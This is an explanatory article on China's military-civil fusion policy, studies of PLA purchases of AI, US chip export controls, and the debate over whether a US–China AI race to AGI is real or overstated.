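# China's military-civil fusion in the debate over a US–China AI race and safety cooperation

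## What military-civil fusion is and how much civilian AI reaches China's military

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking its civilian economy and research to its defence sector, so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. The military beneficiary is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The policy focuses on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, such as drones, satellites, robots and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

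Outside China, military-civil fusion is best known for leading American officials to conclude that civilian AI in China is military AI. Their premise comes from the US State Department's 2020 guide *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, which called "the elimination of barriers" between China's civilian research and commercial sectors and its military a key part of the strategy. If that is taken literally, a better chatbot from a company in Hangzhou also benefits the PLA.

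Much American policy relies on this inference. It supports the race framing, which describes US and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side must win, sometimes by being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Eric Schmidt chaired and which published its final report in March 2021, is among the bodies that have cited fusion as a reason to compete harder. The inference also supports the chip controls, the US export rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and remote use of them. Those rules aim to limit China's compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Whether the inference is sound depends on what the PLA buys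 and from whom.

### From Deng to Xi

Chinese leaders have wanted something like fusion since the end of the Mao era. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (*junmin jiehe*), which encouraged state-owned arms makers to also make civilian and dual-use goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term, *junmin ronghe*, in 2007. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the emphasis then shifted. Deng wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi Jinping wants to join the two sectors so that civilian companies and laboratories also strengthen the military.

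Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in 2015. The 2016 five-year plan gave it its own subsection and named three priority domains: the sea, space and cyberspace, according to Martinson (2026) in The Diplomat article *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*. AI was not one of them. English-language state media usually wrote "integrated military and civilian development", which sounds milder than the Chinese. Analysts tend to prefer "fusion", and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* notes that Chinese scholars now accept that translation as accurate.

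On 22 January 2017 the Communist Party's Politburo created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development and put Xi at its head, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017). An encyclopedia infobox wrongly gives the year as 2014. The commission reports to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the party. When it first met in full, on 20 June 2017, Xi had three other Standing Committee members as deputies: Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan and Zhang Gaoli, the vice-premier in charge of the economy. The Indian research centre CCAS lists them in *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*. All three have since left office.

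Xinhua described the new body's tasks as "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major issues. In practice, it can set priorities for the party, the ministries and the PLA, and the provinces set up their own commissions and offices to carry them out. No statute lets it compel private companies to take part. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese legislators put a law to promote fusion on their agenda in March 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but that the draft then made little headway. Chinese experts complained that fusion lacked legal standing.

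AI came into the Central Commission's remit somewhat indirectly in 2017. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, made military-civil fusion one of the tasks in its national AI plan. According to China Policy's *promoting civil–military collaboration*, the Central Commission used its second full meeting, in September, to call for cloud computing, big data and the internet of things in military logistics, and for lower thresholds for civilian firms. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists AI and robotics among the technologies where fusion might matter most.

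Beijing now seldom uses the term "military-civil fusion" in public. Martinson dates Xi's last public mention of it to about 2019, and it last appeared in the government's annual work report that year. The five-year plans of March 2021 and March 2026 both left it out. Martinson argues, with decent evidence, that Beijing hid the policy because American countermeasures had made the name harmful to use. The party's charter still listed the fusion strategy after its 2022 revision, and fusion offices in Shandong and Hainan are still at work. A Qingdao laboratory that civilian scientists share with the navy's submarine academy dropped the phrase from its name but continued the same research. However, the offices' survival doesn't show how much they get done, and McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the silence unclear, though they judge that the goals have stayed the same.

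The phrase "national strategic integration" has replaced "military-civil fusion". Xi used a longer version, about building "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", in his report to the Party Congress of October 2017. The newer idea is broader, and an analysis in War on the Rocks treats fusion as one part of it. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) describes an attempt to build a deeply integrated civil-military system across many economic and technological domains, and adds that it is opaque and still in its infancy.

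### How the policy works

In January 2021 CNAS disputed four beliefs then common in Washington: that fusion was new and Xi's own idea, that it gave China a clear and perhaps decisive military advantage, that Chinese law compelled companies to take part, and that nearly every Chinese company already did. The first is wrong, because the policy's history goes back to Deng. Whether the other three are right depends on how the policy works.

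Military-civil fusion is supposed to solve a procurement problem. For decades the PLA bought from a few state-owned conglomerates with protected monopolies and little reason to improve, while the more inventive companies sold to consumers. CNAS read the leadership's constant urging as a sign that this was changing slowly. Since 2015 officials have opened public platforms on which outside companies can bid for military work. Companies that develop advanced weapons still need a licence, and in 2016 only about 1,000 private enterprises had one. When CNAS wrote, companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the necessary licences, which would have excluded many of the biggest technology firms. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty.

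Between 2015 and the publication of the CNAS brief, state bodies and commercial investors set up more than 35 funds for companies connected with military-civil fusion, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion. This widely cited figure needs careful reading because it adds up what the funds expected to raise over several years. CNAS found some evidence that funds did not spend all they had raised, or claimed to have raised more than they had. It also left open whether some funds simply passed the money back to the state conglomerates.

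Much of the rest happens locally, in industrial parks and special zones. Tianjin has built up clusters for AI and high-performance computing, and its AI military-civil fusion centre works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. One of the centre's partners, SubBlue, makes underwater robots for defence and commercial customers. Local schemes like this differ considerably, despite Beijing's talk of "top-level design".

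Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, told a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". CNAS could find no such law. People sometimes had in mind a 2017 amendment to the Chinese Communist Party's constitution, but that document binds party members and lists fusion as one of several strategies. The National Security Law of 2015 and similar statutes do impose duties on every citizen and company, but they are too vague to amount to a working system of forced transfer.

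This is less reassuring than it may sound because, as CNAS explained, a Chinese company has little recourse if the state badly wants something it owns, with or without a statute. But seizing inventions one at a time is a poor way to get thousands of suppliers to collaborate on a complicated weapon, and companies stall. When a regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing firm Didi, the company sent paper printouts. So the policy works mostly through incentives. Registered military suppliers get subsidies and some prestige, and a public contract can lead to private ones with better margins.

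By 2019, incentives had drawn few companies into defence work. Chinese experts estimated that year that 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech firms were involved, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 per cent in 2010.

Chinese specialists also apply the term military-civil fusion to the American system, and they regard the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion. The integrated circuit, GPS and the internet all came from American government money and private industry working together. In 2015 Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the body that commands the PLA, called for a military-industrial complex like the American one, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese president takes on new role to spearhead civilian-military tech transfer*. The PLA has since borrowed parts of the American system. It runs technology contests in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's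 research agency, and it opened an outreach group in Shenzhen similar to the Pentagon's office for working with Silicon Valley. One difference is that American companies can take their government to court or complain to the press.

### What the PLA buys

The CNAS brief assessed participation at the time it was written and predicted that it would grow. The best later measurement comes from McFaul and colleagues, who collected 2,857 AI-related award notices (announcements of contract winners) that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They sorted the notices with keyword lists and a language model, and a person settled the cases where the two disagreed. The notices covered drones, simulators, virtual-reality trainers and data-processing systems as well as language and vision models, so an "AI-related" contract may have little to do with the kind of AI that makes headlines.

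1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' awards to their parent organisations, and groups them by their self-reported ownership.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more awards | Total value of priced contracts | Average priced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
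| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Most of the suppliers are newcomers, but the old suppliers still lead in rank and money, so any one of these measures is misleading on its own. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers report no state ownership, and these companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. However, 11 of the top 15 suppliers are state-owned firms or defence-affiliated research institutions, and one electronics conglomerate, CETC, won 90 contracts. State-owned enterprises make up about an eighth of the suppliers in the table but received about 63 per cent of the money.

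The sums are small compared with Chinese military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that include a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Procurement is growing moderately. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues report it as 16 per cent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent.

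Some of the 243 companies look more like a new group of small defence contractors than civilian businesses that the military has drawn on. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the 243, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners included executives of its former parent. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a whole weapons system. Its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft-design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. Other companies fit the dual-use description better, such as JOUAV, a Chengdu drone maker that won 12 contracts and says it has customers in 40 countries.

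The universities' contracts are stronger evidence for the American claim. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven, including one of Tsinghua's for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms navigate, although an Australian tracker of Chinese universities' defence links rates the university "low risk". McFaul and colleagues point out that such contracts are for applied work with clear military uses rather than basic research.

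The study covers only public tenders, so it misses classified purchases and almost certainly understates the total. It also relies on what companies report about themselves, and its authors expect many of the 243 to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The study can't show that fusion policy caused the pattern, because China's technology sector grew enormously over the same two decades and many of these bidders might have appeared without Xi's encouragement.

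*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a second CSET study, examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. These show what the PLA asked for, which may differ from what it received. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes and experiments, and the study found no request for a major weapons system. The PLA wanted software to support commanders' decisions, partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers. It also wanted better ways to find American ships and submarines, tools to use against American satellites, gait recognition, and programs that make and detect deepfakes. The requests were very explicit, probably because the PLA was writing for companies it does not usually work with. The study does not count requests by type, so it does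 not show which uses matter most.

PLA authors sound more hesitant in their own writing. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked publications between January 2024 and July 2025. The writers focus on logistics and on the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, which they hope AI will speed up. They also worry about scarce data, inadequate algorithms, commanders who do not understand AI and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They pay little attention to escalation or to AI systems that escape control, both routine subjects in Western writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journal articles can be a poor guide to what military units do. Still, these worries are hard to reconcile with the idea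 that the PLA already absorbs whatever the civilian sector makes.

The most direct evidence about China's leading AI companies comes from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), which reports PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek model for translation, document drafting and flight-path analysis. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The PLA has also sought DJI drones, Unitree's robot dogs and Nvidia chips, some of them under US export controls. These requests don't prove that the PLA received what it asked for, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't allow comprehensive claims about how far it has adopted military AI.

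Even so, this is leading civilian AI on its way into military use. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download. A contractor can build a system for the PLA on one of them without the developer's consent or help from the Central Commission, and any other military can use the same models. CNAS made a similar point in 2021 about the shared AI platforms of Baidu, Alibaba and others, and noted that military users can draw on open American tools in the same way.

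## How military-civil fusion became an argument for an AI race and for chip controls

If the PLA can use what China's civilian companies build, an American company that sells to a civilian buyer in China may be supplying the military as well. Officials in the first Trump administration relied on this reasoning a good deal. CNAS recounted how they urged Microsoft and Google to stop working with Chinese counterparts, and even advocated "decoupling" from China. Applied to AI chips, the reasoning has four steps:

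1. AI that civilians develop in China reaches the PLA.
2. A foreign seller cannot tell which Chinese buyers will end up helping the military.
3. Export licences that depend on who the buyer is, or claims to be, therefore fail.
4. The United States must therefore withhold whole classes of chip from the country.

The PLA buys some of its AI from universities and private companies, which supports a modest version of the opening claim. Even if only a few Chinese technology companies do military work, the argument for chip controls still holds as long as sellers can't tell which ones.

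### Telling civilian buyers from military ones

In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily one state can tell another's military uses of a technology from its civilian uses. Chips are ambiguous for technical reasons, since the same processor can train a translation model or a targeting model. Kot adds that the uses are harder to tell apart when private companies are subordinate to the state, and when civilian and military industry are closely interwoven, as military-civil fusion intends.

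American policy long assumed that sellers could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under rules from 1996, Chinese civilian buyers could import computers rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule set out a general policy of approving exports for civilian use and refusing those that would contribute directly and significantly to Chinese military capabilities. The policy was permissive in practice. In 2020 the United States exported about $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, 97.9 per cent of it without a licence.

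The Commerce Department used the Entity List to restrict what American exporters could send to organisations it distrusted. The number of Chinese names on the list grew almost sixfold after the department added Huawei in May 2019, reaching 1,065 by April 2025. Kot found "military-civil fusion" in the official justifications for listing 175 Chinese companies, about a sixth of the total, and "military modernization" in those for at least 471.

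A list of companies is little use against a buyer nobody has identified yet. Civilian companies also tend to have better access to foreign technology than China's arms makers, which makes them useful importers. Officials can also struggle to defend a listing in public. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on a Pentagon list, and the Pentagon removed the company. Kot concludes that Washington came to see listing companies one by one as inadequate and turned to restrictions on the whole country.

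This history is plausible, but fusion doesn't explain all of it. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Whether a buyer was military hardly mattered then, but it began to matter after the Tiananmen crackdown, the Soviet collapse and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Under Xi, fusion and American hostility grew at the same time. Kot also admits that a single case study is a limited test of the theory.

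Another, more mundane reason for blanket controls is that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip after it leaves the country, as CNAS (2024) pointed out. This would be a problem even if China had no fusion policy. Better tracking could solve that problem, though a tracker can't show whether a civilian laboratory is using its chips for a PLA contract.

### What the NSCAI recommended

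The NSCAI made its case for competition mostly on grounds other than military-civil fusion. Neither *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* nor the executive summary of its *Final Report* mentions the policy. In the letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they called an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to pass the United States within a decade. The executive summary adds that advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first.

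In NSCAI's chapter on competition, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners wanted the government to lead more on technology, but said they were not calling for a state-directed economy or "China-style 'military-civil fusion.'" They also wrote that Chinese progress in AI would not worry them as a security matter if China were not a single-party authoritarian state that threatens American interests. That objection is to the regime, so it would apply even if Chinese companies never sold anything to the PLA.

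In March 2021 the commission recommended stricter export controls on chipmaking equipment than on AI chips. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their licensing and move towards "presumptive denial" (refusal unless there is a good reason to approve) for advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China, especially the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The goal was to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced microelectronics. For finished AI chips, the commission asked only for reporting requirements and targeted controls based on how buyers used them, to keep the chips out of human rights abuses.

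The commission also wanted to keep most research ties. The commissioners argued that American science gains from contact with Chinese work, and that 85 to 90 per cent of the Chinese doctoral-level researchers who study in the United States stay after graduating. They made an exception for people with links to foreign military and intelligence institutions, and wanted a special review of their visas. This proposal did concern military-civil fusion, since it would update a 2020 presidential proclamation that barred certain students and researchers connected with the strategy.

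The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), remembered for wanting the United States to win the AI competition, also recommended two sets of talks with Beijing. One would cover emerging technologies and look for ways to work together on problems such as climate change. The other would be a security dialogue about military AI, including how a conventional conflict might escalate by accident. China had resisted American attempts to start such a dialogue for nearly a decade, though the commissioners saw signs of new interest. The commission's action plan, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), separates the two so that political disputes do not disrupt talks about crises.

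NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommends that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from China and Russia. The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such promises but thought the promises could still help, because a country that believes its rivals have not automated their launch systems has less reason to automate its own.

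### The October 2022 rule

Nineteen months later the United States went well beyond the commission's advice on AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, required licences to sell advanced AI chips anywhere in China and said it would deny most applications by default.

BIS (2022) cited military-civil fusion twice in explaining the rule. The first mention is a general description of fusion as part of China's effort to modernise its defences. The second almost exactly matches Kot's problem, saying that fusion makes it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". But that passage is about Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS gave more direct reasons for controlling the sale of finished AI chips. It said China was using advanced computing for military decision-making, electronic warfare,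 the design of nuclear and other weapons, and surveillance of its citizens. Readers therefore have to assemble the full four-step argument from different parts of the text.

The rule restricts chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and have a processing power score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

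Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* names Nvidia's A100 among the chips that the company could no longer ship to China. Nvidia advertised it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with links that carry 600 gigabytes per second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it just meets both thresholds. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links kept it outside the definition until BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Both tests applied regardless of the customer, so a hospital that wanted A100s needed the same licence as a missile laboratory.

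### From 2023 to the data-centre rule

BIS cited fusion again in the October 2023 update, according to Kot. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls into a worldwide scheme with three tiers of countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the scheme that May.

The idea is most firmly written into the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The 2021 defence act behind the list counts a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry as a military company. Kot's 2025 table of major technology firms shows Tencent on the list, but not Alibaba or Baidu. The Pentagon has since added both, along with the carmaker BYD. A listing does not stop American companies from doing business with these firms, but it can add to pressure for sanctions that would.

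Policy on chip sales went back and forth, as Hudson Institute fellow Feith (2026) describes in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. It lifted the block in July, and in December it also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, but not of Blackwell, Nvidia's best generation of chips. The Commerce Department attached fairly restrictive licensing rules, and no H200s had reached China by April 2026.

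Licensing H200s for China is hard to reconcile with the fusion argument, because licensing assumes that some Chinese buyers are acceptable and that officials can identify them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 requirements as difficult to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

On 16 November 2026 the administration filed a rule tightening controls on chips outside China, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with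 an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

BIS (2026) announced this rule without mentioning military-civil fusion. The stated aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. One press release is weak evidence that Washington has dropped the military-civil fusion argument, especially as the restrictions the rule protects date from 2022. Still, a test based on where a company has its headquarters treats a Chinese games studio and a Chinese arms maker alike, without requiring evidence or even suspicion of a link to the PLA.

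### Keeping a general lead

Many supporters of chip controls argue instead that the United States should stay ahead in advanced AI overall, whoever in China would be buying the chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that a comfortable lead would leave time to make it safe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that chip controls could decide whether China keeps pace in building AI smarter than almost all humans. Export control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, read the 2022 rule as reflecting a similar belief that China's ability to make advanced chips is a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

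Feith argues mainly along these lines, and expects compute to decide the competition. He mentions fusion once, as one of several sources of China's drive for self-reliance. His figures show a large American lead. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

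The fusion argument and the argument for a general lead need different evidence. The fusion argument would weaken if sellers could reliably identify military users, but the general-lead argument would not, because it depends on how much compute matters and whether being ahead brings a lasting advantage. The two arguments also support different degrees of control. A contractor can probably run an existing open model on modest hardware for many of the small projects that the PLA advertises, so denying China large numbers of the best chips would do little to stop such work. But it could slow the development of the next generation of Chinese models, which the PLA might also use.

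### Do the controls work?

Smuggling is the most obvious problem. Feith cites an independent analysis which estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters reported that Super Micro's buyers included two universities close to the PLA that were already on the Entity List.

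Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the controls are hurting China, since nobody would go to such trouble for chips they could buy legally or make at home. This is reasonable, and leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described chip shortages. But it is a better defense of controls meant to preserve a general US lead than of controls meant to keep chips from the PLA. The US can keep its lead despite a lot of smuggling, because only the ratio of US to Chinese computing power matters, while a few hundred servers at a university that does military research may be all that a PLA project needs.

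Chinese companies have also rented American chips, which is easier than smuggling them. They have used the chips through the cloud in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Virginia, without the chips crossing a controlled border. A gap left by the end of the Biden scheme apparently also let their foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell servers outright, until BIS issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. Feith complained in June that Washington had known about remote access for years and done nothing lasting about it. The November rule addresses much of that complaint, though its effect will depend heavily on what BIS counts as "significant" computing power.

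Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its push for self-reliance in chips began before the restrictions. He adds that Huawei's latest chip still trails the H100, which dates from 2022. These examples show that Beijing pursues self-reliance with or without controls, but controls may still add to the effort, and a chip industry can take longer than four years to mature.

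Nvidia and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, have argued for selling chips to China. They reason that if Chinese developers build on American chips, they stay dependent on American technology, and Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve. Kot describes a similar argument from a "Run Faster" coalition of officials in the 1990s, who held that if American firms refused to sell, foreign ones would, and that the lost revenue would weaken companies on which the American military relied. They could make this case only for goods that would not directly help the PLA.

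Feith thinks market share in China is the wrong measure, because chips sold there help Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services that they can export to compete with American ones. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, added the argument about military-civil fusion in January 2026. He wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help as it would any ordinary customer, when no public information tied DeepSeek to the PLA, and that the PLA later used DeepSeek's models.

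The debate over chip controls depends largely on whether an American chip sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total. At present it would probably add to the total, because Huawei makes so few chips and its customers report shortages. Over time, lost sales could hurt Huawei, but only if Beijing allows it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that China can approve imports selectively or require buyers to take domestic chips as well. Feith himself suggests that official resistance may be one reason no H200s had arrived by April.

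On 16 October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

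## The case that the race is overstated, and the replies to it

### Three different contests

People use "AI race" for at least three contests between the United States and China. In military competition, each country tries to use AI better in its armed forces than the other does. In competition for leadership, they compete for economic growth, export markets and the best technology. In an AGI sprint, whoever builds AGI first gains lasting dominance over everyone else.

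The idea behind the AGI sprint comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". An AI far cleverer than people might, for instance, disable an enemy's command systems or improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Sam Roggeveen points out in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that "race" suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. That fits the AGI sprint, but exporting software or equipping an army has no obvious finish line.

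Military-civil fusion is evidence of military competition, but it does not prove that China is sprinting to AGI. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 does not use the phrase, but chapter 56 includes a pledge to "improve the channel for military adoption" of advanced civilian technology, in Euclera's translation. The defence publisher Janes reads the plan as giving priority to the PLA's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, unmanned systems and networks. Neither these goals nor most of the drones and data systems that the PLA buys require AGI.

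American advocates of racing often move between the contests. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance", which sounds like the AGI sprint. But according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei moves from AGI to military competition when he lists "robust military superiority" among the forms of leverage the United States might have after AGI.

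Critics also conflate the race to build AGI with competition in military AI. Transformer attributes bigger Pentagon AI budgets partly to an exaggerated race story, but most of its evidence against that story concerns AGI. Showing that China has no plan to build AGI doesn't address concerns about PLA drones.

### Is China sprinting to AGI?

The critique of race talk goes back to a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that talk of a race could do harm even if there was no race, by encouraging developers to neglect safety and making conflict more likely. A fair-sized literature followed. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites six works that challenge the idea of an AI arms race, and Cambridge researchers published an anthology of such essays, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

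Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued more specifically that China is not racing to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a paper of his that says the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in significant respects remains one. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that the real AGI race is among American companies.

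China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, supports the case that the race is overstated. In *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, China's State Council (2025) set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in fields that range from farming to elder care. Transformer points out that the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't appear. However, a government would not normally announce a research programme in a policy about adoption, and the State Council also called for new model architectures and for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

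General AI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. It takes the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that scaling up today's methods is the only route. Euclera's English version describes China as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese sentence, quoted in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively".

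The Chinese term may not mean AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post and Transformer both prefer "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a machine that matches people at everything. But the plan also includes an item, which neither Transformer nor Trivium mentions, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", though the item comes at the end of a paragraph about brain research and brain diseases, with no budget or date.

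Transformer also argues that a serious state effort to build AGI would have to centralise compute, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. The plan mostly supports this, since it favours market-oriented construction of data centres and cheaper computing for small companies, which would spread compute out. But it also includes a national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, and feasibility studies for very large clusters, which could make it easier to concentrate compute later.

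American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and four American companies, including Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But the gap is poor evidence of what Chinese companies want. Chan attributes their shortage of compute to American chip controls and scarce capital, so they might spend far more if they could.

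In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". One reason they gave was the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Beijing's draft export controls from the same month weaken that point a little, but they exempt open-source releases and so bear little resemblance to the secrecy of a nuclear weapons programme.

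Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh in support, so their view is only partly independent of his. Chan is better corroboration because he calls export controls "a critical policy tool" and still told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the government, though nobody can rule out a secret programme by reading published plans.

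### Who promoted the race, and what they gained

Transformer attributes much of the American belief in a race to lobbying. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to compete. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". A year later, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

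Military suppliers made similar arguments. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War".

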